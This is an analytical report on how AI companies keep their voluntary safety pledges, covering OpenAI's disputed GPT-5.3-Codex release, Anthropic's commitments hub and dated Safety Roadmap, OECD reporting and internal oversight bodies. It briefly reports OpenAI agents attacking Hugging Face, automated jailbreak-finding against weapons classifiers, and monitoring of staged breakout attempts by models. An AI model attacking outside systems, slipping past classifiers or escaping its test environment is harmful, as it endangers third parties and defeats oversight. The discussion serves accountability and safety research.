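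OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company used indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

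The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global rankings for completing tasks independently. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

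This last objection is hard to answer because OpenAI published its clarification in a report on the model that the clarification exempted. Its staff may have understood the framework that way all along, but outsiders cannot check this. If the staff had not read it that way, the need to release the model could have influenced how they resolved the ambiguity.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the model in two different ways. When it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, it applied the safeguards. But it did not apply the extra safeguards for autonomy, which it couldn't measure directly, because the model had not demonstrated autonomy in indirect tests. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as stronger evidence about autonomy than the company published. But a framework should make clear whether staff must apply safeguards when the evidence is inconclusive, because otherwise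 they can choose whichever rule suits the release.

The question has legal consequences because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan reported that California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company write its own plan and change it when necessary.

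Calvin and Johnston raised a similar question in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They told Fortune (2026) that an internal OpenAI model appeared to have reached the framework's Critical level for hacking. At that level, the company must put prescribed safeguards in place before continuing development. Anyone can compare a model's behaviour with the published definition, but staff act on the company's own finding about whether the model meets it. As with Mythos Preview, a pledge that depends on such a finding needs a deadline by which the company must make it.

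### When vagueness is useful

Some vagueness helps a company keep a pledge well. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced much of its detailed list of ASL-3 measures with descriptions of the results it wanted, so that it could change its methods as its understanding improved. The pledge to make models "robust" to misuse similarly let staff choose their methods, and Anthropic published a forecast about jailbreaks that readers could later check.

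The disputes over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.3-Codex were instead about whether a duty applied at all. This kind of vagueness is more dangerous because a company that decides a job wasn't required may leave no work to examine, whereas critics can at least examine a required job done badly. Critics also first have to win an argument about what the pledge means.

The September 2023 version of the White House commitments is limited to "more powerful" models but doesn't say how to measure power. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as its predecessor on hacking puzzles and one set of biology questions, and slightly better at attacking web applications. OpenAI also described it as the most capable model yet for coding tasks. The company could call it more powerful because of its coding, or roughly as powerful overall. OpenAI did test the model, but a company that preferred not to could argue that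 such a model was only as powerful as its predecessor, so the pledge didn't apply.

The word "robust" is the obvious problem in the Joint Commitment of 2026. The signatories can define it in the minimum standards due in January. For each standard, they should be able to describe in advance a result that would show a company had failed to meet it. A standard that requires "appropriate monitoring" describes no such result. If it required monitors to catch a stated share of staged attempts by a model to break out of its test environment, a company's auditor could find that its monitoring system wasn't good enough. The company could still choose its own system. The signatories needn't prescribe every control, since a method that works this year may fail against next year's models.

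## Whether pledges become tracked and staffed work

After a company decides what a pledge means, people have to do the work, and somebody has to check that it was done. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages, describes what the company does to meet its voluntary commitments. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets safety goals with target dates and reports what became of them. The Roadmap is much better evidence of follow-through, because anyone can see when a dated goal is late.

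### One page for many pledges

By November 2024, Anthropic had 72 promises to track, all made in the previous 16 months. It published them in an early version of its voluntary commitments hub. Its policy chief called the hub an attempt to "walk the walk when you talk the talk" (Swift, 2024, *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*).

Many of the pledges overlapped. An archived copy of Anthropic's hub lists eight, including the Seoul commitments, a code of conduct for AI developers from the Group of Seven (G7) governments, and agreements on elections and child safety. Several of them cover testing models and reporting on risks. When it launched the full hub in February 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it wanted one framework that would satisfy all these demands for documentation.

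The hub groups the company's practices by theme, such as risk assessment or cybersecurity, and ends most groups with a list of "Related Commitments". For example, Anthropic describes its system cards, Risk Reports and safety frameworks once, in a section on public reporting, and links that section to three pledges. Otherwise, staff would have to describe the same work three times and update all three descriptions whenever it changed.

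Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows the saving. Anthropic filed it in April 2025 with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that collects companies' reports on how they follow the G7 code. In the report, 36 of the 39 answers refer the reader to the hub.

Some of those answers don't address the question. The OECD asked whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats, which the White House signatories had promised in 2023. Anthropic referred to two parts of the hub, one of them titled "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". In the archived copy, that part covers outside assessments, suppliers and features for business customers, among other things, but neither part describes a programme for detecting insider threats. Anthropic may well have had one, but readers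 can't tell from its answer.

The hub also links techniques to pledges too loosely for a reader to check a particular pledge. In the July 2026 version, the section on risk assessments lists nine techniques that Anthropic "may employ", followed by four related pledges. A reader can't tell which technique serves which pledge, or which pledge Anthropic would break by dropping a technique. The company says it runs some tests "at defined intervals" but doesn't give the interval there. A few entries are more specific, such as the one committing it to a Risk Report every three to six months. For most pledges, though, the hub gives no owner, no date and no result that would count as failure.

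On the hub, Anthropic publishes some measures of its activity, such as how many accounts it bans and how many reports it sends to the US clearing house for child abuse material. If the number of bans doubles, the company may have become better at catching abuse, or it may simply have more abusive users.

### The White House pledges disappear

In early March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from the hub. These included promises to share information about managing risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A separate pledge against AI-generated sexual images remained. The deletion looked political because President Trump had recently revoked President Biden's order on AI.

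Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still followed the commitments. He said the deletion "isn't a change in substance" and that Anthropic was working on a fix.

The change of president had not ended the pledge. According to the text the White House published in September 2023, the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

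Clark's answer is plausible, since nobody has shown that Anthropic stopped doing anything it had promised. But the hub is little help in checking it. The archived copy lists the 2023 White House commitments among its pledges but links none of its practices to them. That copy is dated November 2024 but mentions a project that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so it is unclear whether it predates the deletion or follows the fix. The July 2026 version also links no practices to the commitments, although several, such as testing by outsiders, clearly serve them.

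If Anthropic could delete a pledge from the hub without changing anybody's work, then it doesn't use the hub to assign that work. It may have a private list with owners and deadlines. If so, the hub is a description for outsiders, which is useful but doesn't show whether the company is falling behind on a pledge. A watchdog group had to point out the gap publicly, which suggests that nobody at Anthropic was routinely comparing the page with what the company had signed.

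### Eight dated goals

Anthropic began the Roadmap in February 2026, as part of the rewrite that dropped its promise to pause. The company hopes the Roadmap's goals will help departments with different managers coordinate, as it believes the ASL-3 target did. The public version leaves out some details for security and commercial reasons, but all full-time employees can read the full version.

Anthropic keeps a log of changes and archives the original wording in *Previous goals*, so readers can compare results with what the company first promised. The table shows the eight goals from February and their status in late November 2026.

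| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Later changes | Outcome by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic chose two, then moved a phase of one from 15 May to 30 September | Both "broadly" achieved, according to Anthropic |
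| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Anthropic recorded it as met on 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Looser deadline for publishing revisions | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
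| Record and monitor all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Make a large number of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |

In October Anthropic added two policy goals. It would publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who pays them and what they may see. By 15 January 2027 it would publish ideas for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it had decided not to. Both were still open in late November.

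Three of the February goals only required Anthropic to write or begin something. Anthropic was highly confident that it would finish the retention report and choose its security projects, and it did both. This shows that it pays attention to its own deadlines, but a company could meet such goals without becoming any safer. Even the policy goal, which called for "ambitious" proposals, left Anthropic to judge whether its published proposals were ambitious enough.

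### A report that led to no new goal

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention" so that they can trust it with sensitive information. This also makes it harder to detect people who misuse its models, because investigators have fewer records to review. The February goal was to study which customers should get zero data retention and how to keep it safe as models improve.

Staff sent the report to the company's leaders three days before the deadline. Anthropic then had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it would not set one, and on 5 May it announced that it would not. This met the requirements in the detailed text of the goal. In the summary above that text, however, Anthropic had promised to "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it".

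Anthropic explained that it was already working on a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and that its "other internal processes" would provide enough pressure to finish it. Those processes may be enough, since not every project needs a public deadline. But outsiders can't assess them, and a company could give the same reason for almost any goal it didn't want to publish. The public had a date for the report, which was useful only as a step towards better practices, but has no date for the improvement itself.

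### Moving people from one goal to another

The security projects show more about how a company allocates its staff. Anthropic chose two in April. One was to build a small prototype of its daily work under extreme security, with networks cut off from the internet and strict physical controls. The other was to develop a way of proving that an output came from a particular set of model weights. An attacker who secretly altered a model could then be caught, because the altered model's outputs would fail the check.

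The first phase of the extreme security project only required staff to list the components they would need and estimate the costs and timelines by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It had decided to use the people and money to speed up its broader programme of security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety in the near term. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two.

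This decision looks sensible. Karnofsky had worried that ASL-3 drew too much effort into one ambitious security measure at the expense of duller, more general ones, and here the company moved resources toward the latter. A rigid deadline would have kept staff on the less valuable project just to avoid embarrassment.

Outsiders still can't check whether the move worked. Anthropic had said it would accelerate the work, but the target for the broader improvements was 1 July 2027 both in the Roadmap it published on the day of the change and in the November version. It brought no date forward, and it did not publish how many people moved or what they finished. None of the archived goals lists an owner, a team or a budget, so this brief mention of "resources" is one of the few signs of how the company staffed any of them.

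Anthropic says it will try not to make its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". But inability and a change of priorities are hard to tell apart, because a company that lacks the staff for two projects can always say it preferred the one it kept. The distinction would be easier to believe if, each time Anthropic delayed one project in favor of another, it published what the favored project gained.

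By October, engineers on the delayed project had gone beyond the plan to list components. They had built test environments and begun putting some of the controls into the company's real systems. Anthropic also planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", which suggests that the work had reduced its doubts about isolation. But the engineers had not focused on physical security, although the plan included it, because they gave priority to other work. Anthropic said the engineers had tested how much the controls would slow people down, but it did not publish the costs and timelines they were supposed to estimate.

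The project on checking outputs produced a working prototype, and Anthropic now digitally signs all the text that its models pass around inside the company. The signatures have caught one rare, harmless fault. In the announcement declaring success, Anthropic also renamed the technique from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it thought the old name described too narrow an approach. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but verification is an easier standard to meet than proof.

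### The red-teaming target

The most impressive result was on jailbreaks. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers that block dangerous questions about weapons. In February it set out to build an internal method that could match or beat their combined findings. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, because this was a research problem.

Its researchers built an automated system and compared it with the reward programmes that ran between 20 April and 11 September. They compared the system's best attack with the best one from a human participant on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system's attack was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes ran for weeks or months.

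This is close to the kind of target Karnofsky wants, because Anthropic wasn't sure it could succeed and said beforehand what it would compare. The speed also matters because Anthropic's argument for its ASL-3 protections depends on finding and fixing new jailbreaks quickly.

The comparison is narrower than the goal, however. In February Anthropic said the method would focus on chemical and biological weapons, but the published results cover only biological ones. Beating the best human attack on each question also isn't quite the same as matching everything the participants found. If 50 people found 50 different attacks and the system found only one that worked slightly better than any of theirs, the system would win on that question, but engineers would learn less from its attack than from the other 50. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were more substantial overall, which was the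 test it had set, but it had not yet published the details and planned a longer article.

Finding a jailbreak doesn't make anyone safer until someone fixes it, so the result shows that a work stream succeeded but not how much risk it removed. Anthropic took the goal off the Roadmap without setting a harder one for the same team. It had said it would set new goals whenever it met old ones, and it did add some in October, but they concerned policy and the security of data centres and computing platforms.

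### The goal that Anthropic retired

Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. To meet its goal of upholding the document, Anthropic would keep the public version up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and assess how its models behaved, partly by examining their internal workings. It would also thoroughly test its own arguments that the models were safe, probably by checking whether its methods could detect models that researchers had deliberately made untrustworthy.

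In July, the first change moved Anthropic's deadline for updating the public Constitution from 90 days after relevant internal changes to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it weakens the promise by allowing later publication. If staff changed the Constitution in January and deployed the first model trained on it in June, the old deadline would fall in April and the new one in September. The later date is defensible because the document matters less to the public before it has shaped any model in use.

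On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". It reported that it had kept the Constitution current and made the study of models' internal workings an important part of its assessments, but had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It also reported that it had run the check on training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Staff ran the check again on a sample and still found nothing.

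Dropping a check that never finds anything can be good management, because it frees people for more useful work. But a check can find nothing either because there is nothing to find or because it isn't sensitive enough, and the original goal limited this one to inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect. Planting bad examples in the data is an easy way to test whether the check would catch them. Anthropic does much the same when it tests its assessments on deliberately untrustworthy models, but it did not report doing so for this check.

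The results also didn't match Anthropic's expectations. Using evidence from inside its models went well, though Anthropic had been only moderately confident about that part. It had been highly confident about the rest of the assessments, including the testing of its safety arguments, but it fell short on that testing and didn't explain why.

Anthropic said it would spend more time considering which goals work best for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. In late November the Roadmap had dated goals for security, misuse, monitoring and policy but none for alignment, where only the 90-day promise about the Constitution remained. On the same page, Anthropic still wrote that it expected to be doing systematic alignment audits by the time its models could automate the work of large research teams, which it thought could happen as soon as early 2027.

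### Grading its own work

Anthropic sets the goals, decides whether it met them and writes the public account. The account is fairly candid. Anthropic disclosed that it neglected physical security and tested its arguments less than it intended, which nobody outside the company would otherwise have known.

The status labels give a more favorable picture of Anthropic's progress than the explanations beneath them. In the log, Anthropic claims to have "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the extreme security project, while the archive lists the security research simply as "Completed". The goal on the Constitution is labeled "Retired", although Anthropic missed part of it. Going by the labels alone, four goals were completed or fulfilled, one was retired and none were missed.

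The labels also matter inside the company, because managers and board members who are short of time will read them. If "broadly achieved" becomes "completed" by the time it reaches them, a team that did 70% of the work looks the same as a team that did all of it. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by listing the parts of each goal and marking each one as met, partly met or missed. Readers would then have seen a missed part alongside several successes for the goal on the Constitution, which would be fairer to them and to the staff who did the work.

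The archive partly makes up for the labels. Because Anthropic preserves the old wording, readers can see that the deadline for the Constitution moved and that the red-teaming goal once covered chemical weapons. The log also had the correct deadline for the extreme security project, 30 September, while the main page gave 15 September for almost three months. Anthropic corrected the page in July.

The record so far moderately supports the view that public targets lead to work. Teams finished several tasks on time and one difficult task early, without any threat of a pause. There is little evidence on whether Anthropic would keep a goal that became burdensome. The company moved one security project to help another and scaled back two checks, but it has not reported that any goal delayed a model. The goals due in January 2027 should be more informative. For instance, recording and monitoring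 all critical development work would affect researchers' daily work, and some will presumably find it a nuisance.

### What other companies disclose

The OECD's reporting scheme is the easiest place to compare Anthropic with its rivals, because the companies answer the same questions. The scheme began in February 2025, and its first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD encourages companies to update their reports every year.

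Of the companies compared here, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the first round. OECD's *Browse Reports*, which lists everything filed by late November 2026, shows new reports from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, published on 2 October. Amazon filed once, in October 2025. Meta is not named. One American entry from 2026 has no name, so it is unclear whether Google filed again.

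Filing a report is weak evidence that a company has acted on its pledges. The OECD publishes what companies send without reviewing or verifying it. The questions are also general, because they have to suit organizations as different as OpenAI and a Korean preparatory school, both of which have had reports accepted. The form that Anthropic and OpenAI completed in 2025 had questions about how they tested models, whether they trained staff in their policies, and how often they reviewed their security, but none about who was responsible for a particular promise, how many people worked on it, what it cost, or when the company expected to finish.

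A company can volunteer such details but can answer every question fully without them. Filing reports therefore shows only that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were willing to describe their practices, not that any of them put someone in charge of a pledge or gave it a budget.

OpenAI wrote fuller answers than Anthropic about how it identifies risks. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI said it uses scorecards to sort risks into those it can accept, those it must reduce and those that require it to redesign a system or avoid the activity. It also said it tests models at several stages, from before development to after release.

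In its most relevant answer, OpenAI said that when a test finds a problem, "relevant stakeholders" such as model developers, product teams and risk reviewers review the results. They then set priorities according to the problem's impact, the feasibility of a fix and the company's risk thresholds. This process is reasonable, but OpenAI did not say who decides when a risk reviewer wants a fix and a product team calls it infeasible. The Superalignment team lost its disputes over chips when it was similarly unclear who had the final say.

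Another of OpenAI's answers shows why verification would help. As an example of its testing, the company described GPT-4o, which more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries examined over several months before release. Fortune had reported that OpenAI's own staff had only nine days to test the model's safety. Both accounts could be true, because the outside testers worked on unfinished versions and the staff may have been waiting for the final one. But someone who read only OpenAI's answer would think the company had plenty of time.

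Anthropic's form has very little about resources either. In one of the few answers it wrote specially for the OECD, Anthropic said that all new staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy when they join and hear updates at company-wide meetings. That fits Karnofsky's claim that a goal gains force when everyone knows about it, but staff can know about a policy without having time to work on it.

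The OECD (2025) concluded from the first round of reports that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated" ways to assess and reduce risks. That may be true, but nobody verified the reports, and a single round shows only how companies described their methods at one time. Companies also have an incentive to describe their methods as improving.

Companies may also benefit from writing the reports. Participants told the organisers that they had benefited internally, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This is similar to Karnofsky's experience with the ASL-3 report, where having to explain the safeguards exposed their weaknesses. If writing the reports does help in this way, Anthropic's use of the hub has a drawback, because copying a link is much quicker than writing an answer but doesn't make anybody check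 whether the answer is still true.

Three of the leading companies have now filed twice, so readers can compare their answers from one year to the next, though they may not learn much about progress. Company A, the invented developer, could truthfully write in both years that it "limits access to model weights to authorised staff", whether the number of people with access had fallen from 250 to 40 or risen to 400. To tell these cases apart, the OECD would only have to ask for this year's number and last year's.

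## Who inside a company can hold it to a pledge

Better figures on who can copy Company A's weights would help only if they reached someone who could act on them. An engineer who reads the access log might find that 130 people have access when only 40 should. If she can't remove anyone, she can only complain. The chief executive can remove people, but may never see the log or may not want to slow the research down. So the company also needs someone who hears from the engineer directly and is independent of the managers who want to move quickly.

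### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, much of the job of holding the company to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer interprets the policy, approves decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and handles staff reports of suspected breaches. Williams and Freund note that the post has existed since the first version of the policy.

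Combining these powers helps in practice because an officer who can refuse to approve a deployment is in a much stronger position than Company A's head of security, who could only ask research managers for help.

The drawback is that the same person helps write the rules, decides what they mean, approves decisions under them and hears complaints about those decisions. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone that senior can make a team change its plans, but also has a stake in the research the policy might delay.

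Other rules reduce the problem. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name, either to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. A report about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record. Every quarter it tells the board about all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated reporting policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might break the rules.

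Staff can spot a breach only if they know what the company has said it does. Anthropic therefore gives each Risk Report without redactions to at least 200 employees, a group large enough that misleading it would be difficult. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received the unredacted report, but as the company grew, Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

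### How one report could stall

Suppose Company A adopts Anthropic's rules word for word. On 12 January an engineer notices that the filters on questions about weapons have been off for one large customer since November. In its last Risk Report, the company said that only vetted customers were exempt. She doesn't know that the safety officer approved this customer's contract and decided that signing it counted as vetting.

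She might do nothing, because she assumes that somebody senior has agreed to it. Or she might ask informally and be told that the customer is exempt. The matter could end there, because under the RSP the board receives an account of reports, and the policy doesn't mention questions.

If she files a report, she has to choose who gets it. A board member is certain to receive it only if it concerns the officer's conduct, and as far as she knows, it concerns a customer. She may well send it to the officer who made the decision, and the RSP doesn't require the officer to then pass the case to someone else. Sending it to the other executive is only a partial solution, because that executive has to find out what "vetted" means, and interpreting the policy is the officer's job.

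If the officer sincerely believes that the contract was enough, the company records the report as unsubstantiated. The company has to notify the board promptly only of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk, so this one waits for the quarterly update. If the directors had their last update on 5 January, they hear about it in early April. The update could cover it in a single line of a table, since the RSP doesn't set a level of detail. Meanwhile the filters stay off, because nothing in the policy suspends a disputed decision during an investigation.

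If a director asks in April what the report was about, the system works, though twelve weeks late. One strength of Anthropic's rules is that the officer can't conceal a report's existence, because the board hears even about unsubstantiated ones. Two small changes would remove most of the delay. The officer would have to hand over any report about their own decision or interpretation, and the board would receive the text of each report within days.

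California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who manage the most serious risks an anonymous way to report them. The company must update the person who made the report each month on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. But this channel is for violations of the law and specific, substantial dangers to the public, so it might not cover a breach of the RSP, which Anthropic keeps separate from its legal framework.

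### A dispute over retaliation

Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report a breach. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Neither promise allows staff to share confidential information, which is often the evidence for a concern.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whose work put them in a position to see problems early. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

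Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They said they had acted within the company's working norms at the time. They argued that if people could now be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, nobody at OpenAI would know what was allowed. They also reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and they wanted staff to remain free to work closely with outside safety organisations.

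OpenAI replied that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but didn't say what the breach was.

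Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both sides could be partly right, since a person can raise a genuine concern and also mishandle a document. But the three had appealed to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and the public reply came from its research leaders, who were defending the company's decision. A finding from the board's safety committee, after it had reviewed the evidence, would have been worth more, especially to employees deciding whether to speak up.

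In November, OpenAI brought in four organisations as outside assessors who work inside the company. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The restriction may protect trade secrets, but it also prevents a worried employee from using these assessors as a confidential way around management.

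### Who can block a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision to go ahead with a model, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of it only afterward. Approval from the board and the Trust is needed only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with rivals' models.

The Trust's main power is to elect directors and, over time, appoint a majority of the board, according to Anthropic, which describes the trustees as financially disinterested. In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers are useful but slow, and trustees who objected to a release planned for next week could hardly stop it by choosing a new director. Investors could also take the Trust's powers away. When Anthropic announced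 the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change those powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI has one body that advises on safeguards and another that can block releases. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. The other body is the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until safety concerns were dealt with. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee at the same time. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed the committee's power to halt releases. Those commitments make the power harder to withdraw than a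 promise in a voluntary framework.

The committee also had the final say on GPT-6 Astra, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). The report also noted that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents. A committee that says nothing in public may still ask hard questions in private, but neither staff nor the public can know whether it does.

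Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models from human feedback, joined the committee in September. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said this publicly on the day he joined, so he seems unlikely to approve releases out of habit. He also has the technical knowledge to question what the company tells him. But he is one member, and he asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which seems a better test than his presence on the committee.

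Google DeepMind relies more on executives. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability only after a "corporate governance body" had found the case for its safety adequate. On paper, such a body can block a release. The framework named three candidates for reviewing the company's response to dangerous capabilities: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so it is unclear which would decide or what would happen if they disagreed.

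Google DeepMind's own descriptions also make two of these councils sound more like advisers. In April 2025 it said the AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, makes recommendations on safety measures. It said the Responsibility and Safety Council, which the company's chief operating officer co-chairs, advises research and product teams. Senior executives can stop a project, but they aren't independent of management in the way that a committee of outside directors can be.

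### The case for internal audit

Many companies in older industries handle the same difficulty with "three lines", a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. In the first line, the people who do the work manage its everyday risks. In the second, specialists in risk and compliance advise, monitor and object. In the third, internal auditors check whether both groups are doing what they should, and report to the board instead of to management.

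At Company A, research managers give people access to the weights, and the head of security limits the list to 40 people. If the head of security left temporary access out of the count, an internal auditor would find this and tell the board. The auditor has no target for the length of the list, so they lose nothing by finding that it is too long.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* in 2023 that AI companies should adopt internal audit. He wrote that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and that the companies did not seem to follow established practice in managing risk. An audit team could discover which safety practices don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the danger. It could also receive reports from whistleblowers. The engineer at Company A could then have reported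 to somebody with no part in the decision.

Schuett accepts that auditors slow work down, that senior managers can win them over, and that they are useful only if they can recognise a bad practice. That last condition seems especially hard to meet in AI. Somebody who has audited banks can count the people on an access list, but may not notice that a test failed to draw out a model's full ability. Most people who would notice already build or test models, and many of them work for the company that needs the audit.

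Anthropic has parts of an audit function. The RSP commits the company to regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, and the 2024 review found shortfalls. But the policy doesn't specify who conducts these reviews or whether the reviewers report to the board. The Responsible Scaling Officer can't serve as an independent auditor, because the officer approves deployments and would be auditing their own decisions.

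### What the signatories have set up

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 borrows heavily from this tradition. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* says the principle behind it is that management should not be the only judge of its own controls. The table compares the four layers with the three lines and with the two companies that have published the most about their arrangements.

| Layer of the Joint Commitment | Place in the three lines | Anthropic | OpenAI |
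|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Staff who do the work, and risk specialists | Research and product teams; Responsible Scaling Officer | Research and product teams; Safety Advisory Group |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit, if the team is independent of management | Existing internal reviews of the RSP; team due by 31 December | Team due by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Outside the company | Yearly review of procedures; auditor due by 31 December | Four embedded assessors; auditor due by 31 December |
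| Independent board committee | The board | RSP reports go to the full board and the Trust | Safety and Security Committee, which existed before the pledge |

The internal team could become a proper audit function or just another compliance department. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team is to report directly to the board committee, which is what distinguishes internal audit from compliance. But none of the four layers covers who sets the team's budget or appoints its head. If the executive in charge of the controls does both, the team will find it hard to report that the controls don't work.

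OpenAI has taken the most visible step since signing. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. OpenAI said their work supported its commitments under the Joint Commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI had promised embedded assessors before it signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, so had Anthropic, and the pledge as a whole did not go much further than what leading developers had already promised.

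Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have disclosed little or nothing about new checking teams or board committees. According to CNA, the White House announced no progress by any particular company when it set its deadlines in December. The companies agreed to announce by 31 December how they would put their internal controls in place. The checking teams are due a month before the minimum standards, so each team will at first have to check its company's controls against standards the company chose itself.

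The White House may also give the teams a reason to look for problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A company can report only the incidents it notices, so a weak checking team could now embarrass its managers in front of the government.

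An independent board committee might be a real change at Anthropic, because it would have to meet without the chief executive and president, who have both sat on the board. It would matter less at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace even independent directors if they oppose him.

### How much formal authority explains

OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. A law firm later concluded that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, so this was not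 a dispute over a pledge. But directors elsewhere will have learned that a board can lose to a chief executive if the staff and the main investor take his side.

A board can't use its authority over a decision it doesn't know about. In 2022 Microsoft tested a search engine that used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to review such releases first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The people running the test could start it without the board's signature, so giving the board stronger powers would not have helped. A technical lock that kept the model out of use until the board signed would have been more effective.

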